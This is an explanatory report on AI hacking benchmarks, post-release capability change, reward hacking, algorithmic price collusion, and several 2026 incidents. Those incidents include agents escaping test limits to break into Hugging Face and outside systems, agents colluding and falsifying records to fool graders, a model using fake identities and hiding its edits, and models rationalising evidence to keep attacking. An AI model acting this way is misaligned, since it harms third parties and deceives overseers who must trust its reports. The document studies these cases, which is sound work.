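Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from a few of the harder tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which researchers published only after Anthropic had announced the model. ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 capabilities and gives credit for each. All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger the flaws. Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards made some progress beyond that, and Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No other model did this for any of the flaws when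 run with the same surrounding software. Opus 4.6's partial progress could have served as a warning if ExploitBench had existed at the time.

Indexes of general capability provide some evidence about timing. Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training had gained 6 points a year. Anthropic's own version of the index began rising faster in the period leading to Mythos Preview, at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analysts placed the change. The company attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but kept the details private. Outsiders who extend these trends cannot know when a company will find a better way to train models.

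The measured pace of progress also depends on the test. Anthropic also tests how well models exploit flaws in programs that hold cryptocurrency, scoring them by how much money they could have stolen. That amount doubled every 1.1 months among models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months among models since then. Because a single program holding a large sum can dominate the total, this rate is a poor measure of how fast the underlying skill grows.

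### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Much of the sceptics' evidence concerns finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is an unusually hard case, because its developers audit it heavily and had already used several AI scanners on it. But that also means earlier AI tools had probably found most of what Mythos Preview would have found.

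Cheaper models can do some of the same work. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one. SANS, a security training organisation, cites researchers who built a team of agents around a mid-range open model and found ten unknown flaws in Chrome, two of them critical. Much of that result depended on the software around the model.

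The number of flaws found also depends on spending. Companies have reported many more flaws since April, but Anthropic also offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Its own search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

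Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain. The two skills are connected, because a model that can build an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

Some developers had a very different experience from curl's. The main maintainer of Radare2, a tool for analysing programs, writes as pancake. He had already repaired the flaws that an OpenAI scanning service found early in 2026. In the autumn, he received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner and spotted no false alarms among them (pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*). He gave much of the credit to the software Anthropic built around its model. Radare2 was also a hobby project with over a million lines of code, so it probably had more flaws left to find than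 curl did.

### Models released since April 2026

The Firefox test is now nearly useless for comparing Anthropic's best models, as the earlier figures and the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 show.

| Model | Full exploits | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 87% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% | 90% |
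| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98% | at least 98% |

Opus 5 is the most informative of these models. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive hacking tasks. It still produced working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 had almost always failed. This result is better evidence for Anthropic's claim than the original statement, because the model gained much of the skill even though the company was trying not to teach it. If Anthropic is right about why Opus 5 trails the Mythos models, the choice of training also has some effect.

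A newer version of the crash test measures finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each found a flaw in about 79% or 80% of trials, but took complete control of 4, 13 and 17 programs respectively. The similar rates for finding flaws may partly reflect the choice of programs, since Anthropic used only places where a crash was known to be possible. That choice less easily explains the difference in exploitation.

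OpenAI's models have also improved at hacking. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that used real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category. In a separate set of exercises, Astra scored 52% for evading detection, barely above Sol's 51%, so anyone who had predicted a large gain in that skill from the model's overall improvement at hacking would have been wrong.

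High scores on old flaws can also mislead, because a model may have read about them in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when they asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, but the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Memory also cannot explain how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have found previously unknown flaws.

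Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it was better at finding flaws but less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Its capability rose while a dangerous propensity fell, so a forecast of one would have been a poor guide to the other. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the model moderately more capable than the last. Writing about biological risks, he doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a sudden change in advance. The company's hacking tests had the same problem in April.

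### What a forecaster could have known

In February 2026, a bank could have foreseen that AI models would become able to write working exploits for major software. AISI's results showed that hacking ability was doubling in months rather than years. Opus 4.6 could already find serious flaws, so exploiting them was the obvious next step.

But the bank could not have reliably predicted when a model like Mythos Preview would arrive. Extending the trend would have given a date about seven months too late, and the trend's doubling time had just shortened from eight months to 4.7. No one could have said how good the first such model would be, either. Even Anthropic had written, only a month before the announcement, that its leading model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

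Once one company has a model with a given ability, it is easier to predict when others will have it. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so this gap is how long a bank or hospital has to repair its software after a closed model first shows a new skill.

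## How a system's abilities change or come to light after release

An assessment describes a system as it was when it was tested. Afterwards, people can find better ways to use the same model, give it more time, or connect it to new tools and documents. The supplier can also replace it with a newer version, and some products keep learning. A longer or better test could have found an ability that was already in the model's weights, but not one that came with new weights.

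### Better elicitation

Even when a model has not changed, a tester, customer or attacker may find a more effective prompt, or a procedure such as letting the model try again after a wrong answer. The operator (the bank or hospital that runs the product) may never hear of a technique that users share unless someone reads the logs.

Even crude procedures, such as letting a model submit many answers, can raise its test scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five tests and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Compared with the first answer, repeated submissions raised scores by 6.4 percentage points on research-level mathematics and by 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many academic fields. On the exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points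 when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not.

These figures are based on the best answer each model gave. Repeated submissions added 14.2 points on HealthBench, which marks answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria. But models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a nurse without the marking scheme might not notice that the later answer was worse.

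### More computing time per task

A larger token budget gives a model more room to plan, experiment and correct mistakes. The user or operator usually sets the budget and pays for it. An operator therefore knows how many tokens its own system uses, but not how many an attacker uses with the same model.

AISI's tests on two simulated networks show how much the budget matters. "The Last Ones" is a small corporate network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" represents a site with *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In both tests, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

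According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It never finished Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office IT there, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment.

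Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI uses to estimate how fast hacking skill is growing. With a budget of 10 million, AISI would have recorded no successes, because no model it tested could finish the corporate network with fewer than 30 million. Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising at 100 million, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a score still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. A better-funded attacker might have succeeded more often than three times in ten with the same model.

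The token budget also affects forecasts, because the apparent pace of progress depends partly on it. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

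More computing time helps far more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million gained 11.9 points. Computing time is also an inefficient substitute for a better model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much in use to compensate. The gains from extra computing time eventually level off, and models trained with more computing power stay ahead at any budget.

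Token prices fall, so an ability that was too expensive for anyone to use when a regulator approved a product may be cheap a few years later, even if nobody has changed the product.

### New tools and permissions

Giving a model a tool changes the system without changing the model's weights. The operator's staff usually add the tools, so they know the agent can now search a database or run programs, but they may not know what it will be able to achieve by doing so. They know less when the agent writes its own tools.

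*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding test. Its changes included better editing tools, a way to handle long texts and a step for reviewing its own work. The language model inside the agent did not change, so the whole gain came from the surrounding software.

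*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects similar results. An agent called SICA went from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench problems, and a 2026 system built on a small open model reached 78.3% on a set of 60. The selections and models differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the systems. Programming also suits this method unusually well because a computer can check each repair automatically, whereas an agent that arranges hospital discharges would have no such test.

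Most of these agents improved themselves in a laboratory, before anyone used them. Live-SWE-agent extends its own tools while it works on a real task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Ouroboros* (2026) describes an agent that can also change its own core code after deployment and schedule another improvement when it finishes one. The owner chooses one of three modes that limit how far the agent may edit itself, and each core change has to pass a review and leaves a record. The owner can find out exactly which lines of code changed, but would have to test the agent again to learn what it can now do.

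### Stored memory and retrieved documents

Many systems save notes from earlier sessions or look up documents, then add that text to the model's prompt. This can change results as much as a better prompt does. Five worked examples in the prompt improved PaLM's translations into Bengali. A saved correction or a newly uploaded manual can similarly help a model with a task it used to get wrong.

Users change the memory by using the product, and the operator's staff change the documents. The operator can read both if the supplier gives it access, but it may be hard to tell which of several thousand notes caused a new behaviour. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts such changes as a form of learning after release if the system stores the information and it affects later behaviour, so by this definition a product can learn even when its weights are frozen.

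Memory is already an ordinary feature of AI systems. Wilf-Townsend (2025) noted in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that several AI companies carried information about a user from one session to the next. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* that Meta advertised "active memory" in the models it released in October 2026.

### A supplier's update

A supplier can change the weights, standing instructions or safety filters without changing the product's name, and the operator learns only what the supplier announces.

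In May 2026, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The news report *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) said that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities" a month after its launch.

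According to Epoch AI, the weaker version was an internal one from earlier in development, and the stronger version was the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. The model had therefore not improved during that month, and AISI's first evaluation described a less capable version than the one those partners were using.

Ten attempts per network is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, luck would put the newer one at least this far ahead in nearly one comparison in five on the corporate network and about one in ten on Cooling Tower. Since it was ahead on both, luck is an unlikely explanation. The newer checkpoint also gained less from the last part of its budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that its average progress on the corporate network levelled off before 100 million tokens, a little short of the maximum. Its 6 in 10 may therefore be closer to its limit in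 that set-up than 3 in 10 was for its predecessor.

The two versions also behaved differently. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test of whether the model would continue an attempt to compromise research, which the earlier checkpoint did in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. A regulator who relied on tests of the earlier version would have underestimated the released model's hacking ability and overestimated its tendency to sabotage.

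Safeguards can also change between the test and the release. After AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how well the final ones worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

A small change in version number can accompany a large change in the model. Microsoft released a model for routine software decisions in October 2026 and version 1.1 in November. Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that the update had a different base model, made by Google, and could analyse images. Updates can also come too often for anyone to repeat a full safety assessment each time. The company behind the coding assistant Cursor updates one of its models several times a day, according to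 Wilf-Townsend.

A supplier may sometimes prefer that customers do not notice a change in a model's abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would give less effective help with certain AI development work. To do this, it planned to alter prompts, adjust the model's internal signals or add small sets of retrained weights. The company expected the change to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Anthropic withdrew the policy after protests from researchers. The plan would have reduced an ability, but a supplier could also add one without customers noticing.

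### Learning that alters the weights during use

In *continual learning*, a model keeps learning after its initial training from information it encounters during use. One method is *test-time training*, which updates the model's weights or other internal state while it processes new material. In one version, the model answers questions that have no answer key and trains on a reward calculated from its own answers.

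The term covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) distinguishes adapting to a long text while reading it from learning a user's correction and applying it after the original conversation is gone. Success at the first is weak evidence of the second. To show lasting learning, a developer would have to test whether the model still applies the correction when the question is worded differently, and whether its other answers are unaffected.

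As of December 2025, according to Wilf-Townsend, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Narrower products come closer to this. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) announced a continual learning feature to help MVTec's image-recognition software for factories adapt to changes on the production line. Dotson reported that Microsoft's Foundry platform now lets companies apply reinforcement learning to supported models using their own data, with each improvement becoming the baseline for the next. A series of small changes could each pass a comparison with the previous version, yet together take the product far from the version a regulator had seen.

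In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its marked answers on mathematics problems. The software blocked ordinary training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning. In each session, it could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. In five of eight sessions, it withdrew its edit after a check on problems set aside for testing. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

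The edit may have added little mathematical knowledge. The original model often ran out of tokens before it answered, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. After the edit it finished more often, so some of the gain probably came from skill it already had. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model changed nothing, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to zero.

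In another experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model and had the original repair it using only written mathematics problems. The repair also restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. Like the narrow training on flawed code, the repair had effects far beyond its target, but in this case they were beneficial.

An agent may also retrain its model without being asked to. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, one open model powered both a coding agent and the application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain requests into an invented query language, but it got every test query wrong. Researchers asked the agent to make it handle the queries correctly and did not mention training. The agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means to install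 a new model. It retrained the shared model and installed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the tools for it, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. Irregular also showed that a model retrained in this way could repeat sensitive information it had learned, and could stop refusing a request it had learned to refuse. Both problems affected every service that used the model, and anyone who reviewed only the application's code would have missed them.

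Learning of this kind undoes a one-off assessment because the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the main drawback of learning after release as "loss of certification". A released model accumulates test reports, security reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the released file, and proves that the weights cannot leave a fixed range. This proof does not establish a limit on what the model does.

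Wilf-Townsend points out that if each customer's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as customers. He gives the example of an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches a model to discriminate, although its developer had trained it not to. Catching such a change requires comparing the current model with its starting point, including on abilities that nobody meant to alter. *Thomson* (2026) reports such a comparison for a finished model that was trained further, covering general skills and safety as well as the subjects the training was meant to improve. The model's developers chose when to train and test it, whereas a product that learns from every customer would need such checks for as long as it stays in use.

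| Route | What changes | Would the operator know? | Would a test of the frozen model have revealed the new ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | The prompt or procedure | Often not, if outsiders find it | Yes, if the testers had found the same method |
| More computing time | The token budget | For its own use, but not for an attacker's | Yes, with a large enough budget |
| New tools and permissions | The software around the model | Usually, unless the agent builds its own tools | Only if the testers had supplied similar tools |
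| Memory and documents | The text added to the prompt | It could read the text, but might not foresee the effect | Only if the test had included similar text |
| Supplier's update | The weights, instructions or filters | Only if the supplier announces it | Not if the ability came with the update |
| Learning during use | The weights | Only through repeated tests or a record of changes | Not if the model learned the ability in use |

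## How pursuit of a set goal leads to conduct nobody specified

An AI system can also surprise its operator without gaining any new ability. Developers usually specify the result they want, such as a profit or a solved problem, and leave the system to find a way to get it. The system may find a method they never considered and would have forbidden. This can happen even if the system has no aim of its own, because the method serves the aim people gave it.

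OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program earned rewards by hitting targets on the course, so it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. The fault was in what the designers had chosen to reward, so better steering would not have helped.

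During reinforcement learning, a model can find an unintended method that earns a reward and learn to repeat it. An agent can also find such methods while it works, by trying one approach after another. Its designers can forbid particular methods in advance, but only those that someone has thought of. A more capable model has more methods available, so an instruction that was safe with one model may be too loose for the next.

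### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

Pricing is a good place to study this process because the goal is a single number and economists can calculate what competition should produce. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 unit each to make. In every round, the firms' programs each pick one of 15 prices at the same time. A formula then calculates sales, with the cheaper product selling more and some customers buying nothing if both are expensive.

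Each program receives data on its own profit and both prices, and its only goal is to earn as much as possible over time. The programs cannot send each other messages, and they start with no information about the market.

The programs use a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of scores. The table has a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the firms could have charged in the last round, and a column for each of the 15 prices that the program could charge next. Each of the 3,375 scores estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates one score:

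new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new evidence gets, and δ sets how much the next round counts compared with this one. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old score is 6.00, the program earns 0.32, and the best score in the row it reaches next is 6.40, then the new evidence is worth 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.40. The score therefore rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.40 = 6.06.

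The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often, because a program that always picked the price with the highest score would never discover whether another price was better. In the main experiment, they still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. They ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the experiment.

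They measured the outcome by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

Here π is the average profit per firm at the end of a session. The competitive profit, π<sub>N</sub>, is what each firm earns when both charge the most profitable price for a single round, given the other's price. The monopoly profit, π<sub>M</sub>, is what each earns when the two set prices as if they were one company. A profit gain of 0 means normal competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel.

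In the basic market, π<sub>N</sub> is about 0.223 and π<sub>M</sub> about 0.337. If each firm earns 0.320, the profit gain is (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097 / 0.114, or about 0.85, which means the firms have captured 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring. The profit gain averaged 85% in the main experiment, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation.

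High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program might charge them only because it has not learned that lower prices would earn more. To test for collusion, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, a common outcome, the rival cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to around 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. From a starting price of 1.78, cutting the price reduced a firm's long-run profit by 3% to 4%.

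The researchers also tested programs for which this strategy could not work. A program with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a cut, and one that gives little weight to future profits loses little from a price war. Profits in these versions were close to the competitive level. When δ was 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from having to choose among 15 fixed prices. The high prices in the main experiment therefore seem to depend on the threat of a price war, which the programs had learned by trial and error.

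More competition weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random.

### Whether this happens in real markets

The main objection is that the programs learn very slowly. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years if the firms changed their prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues answered that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. Such training would only partly carry over. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

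The simulated market is also simpler than a real one. A real firm may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and a rival cannot always tell this from an attempt to take its customers. Calvano and colleagues found that random changes in total demand left the profit gain at 70% or more, but they did not test lasting changes that affected one firm and were invisible to the other. All their firms used the same kind of program, which may have made coordination easier.

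German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but there was no record of which stations had adopted it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, and found that most came around the time the software arrived. Because stations that buy such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers based their estimates on whether a brand's headquarters had adopted the software.

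Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad put the increase at 28% for two-station markets where both stations had adopted it, and found no change where only one had. If margins had risen just because the software estimated demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. But the researchers could observe only prices, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to avoid price wars by themselves or the software companies had designed them to.

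Finance could be more exposed to this problem, because trading programs can go through millions of rounds in days or even hours. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated such trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their programs had some information about an asset's value and learned how much of the asset to trade. They earned more than competition should allow, again without communicating. In some conditions, they had learned to trade less aggressively under the threat of retaliation. In others, they had all learned to trade too cautiously, because a few unlucky results had steered them away from more aggressive trading. A firm has little reason to replace an overcautious program, because the caution raises the firm's profits as long as its competitors' programs are overcautious too.

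Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. A company could therefore influence its prices through a prompt without knowing it.

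Language models can also describe what the law prohibits, but this doesn't reliably stop them from breaking it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business exercise, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

Competition authorities mostly act against explicit agreements, and none of these programs made one. But Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority can demand a firm's pricing program and test how it responds to price cuts in a simulated market, which it could not do with a human manager.

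### The Hugging Face break-in

Agents can look for unexpected methods on real computer systems, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym's 898 hacking exercises. Each agent had to retrieve a secret by using one stated flaw and was told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the most the models could do.

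OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, or 22%, and some of these may have no solution. Agents stuck on such exercises looked for ways to cheat, and one left a request for help in a shared service they used to install software. Others found the request and began to reply. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board. Of the exercises they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

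The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secrets without doing the exercises. They could have submitted them and received full marks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded from it that the grading software would also check how they had obtained the secrets. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents spent days trying to get around something that wasn't there.

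Some of the agents looked for help on outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the break-in that followed. According to OpenAI, they ran unauthorised commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. By 19 July, they had full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

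The two investigations differ on what the agents were mainly trying to do. OpenAI says a primary cause was agents trying to look up solutions online. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the grading worked, since many were already confident that their exercises were impossible. The agents were pursuing a better score in either case, but the difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

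Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, then continued after another agent, which had no authority to do so, posted permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

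Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise, to get information for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own score. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and that the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. It also found that attempts to find hidden files and grading code had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI's training had therefore encouraged some of the habits behind an attack that nobody at the company had asked for.

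METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its counts of agents and messages. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases of falsification METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic grader.

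The investigation also did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own computers or the earlier training runs, in which agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic began checking its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but the people who set up the tests had given them access by mistake. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Each model worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

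| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
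| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Concluded that it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic changed its mind about what caused the incidents. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, it had not yet found the fourth case. It then considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said about their own beliefs.

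Experiments led to this change. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the system was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it usually continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that was trying to finish the exercise.

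Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other fault it identified was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 responded better to information, going ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model's original result may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

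The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

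In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the person in charge to accept the code, but that person refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

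AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

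The AISI case also limits what one can conclude from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic found that Claude did not try to hide its actions in the four incidents it examined, but those did not include AISI's test, in which an agent did try to hide what it had done.

### What the incidents are evidence of

Some commentators suspected Anthropic of seeking publicity. Constellation Research, which published *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, had asked in an earlier headline whether Anthropic's incidents were a real worry or marketing. Critics also accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of its models to draw attention to them. According to *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), the company reportedly used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, compared with 30 times at OpenAI.

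The evidence for these incidents does not come only from AI companies, which may well choose their words to make their products sound powerful. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. AISI is a government body that does not sell models, and GitHub, which hosts the project in AISI's most serious case, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

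A better objection is that the testers created the conditions for these incidents. They had switched off filters that normally block hacking, and in Anthropic's case someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with public ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

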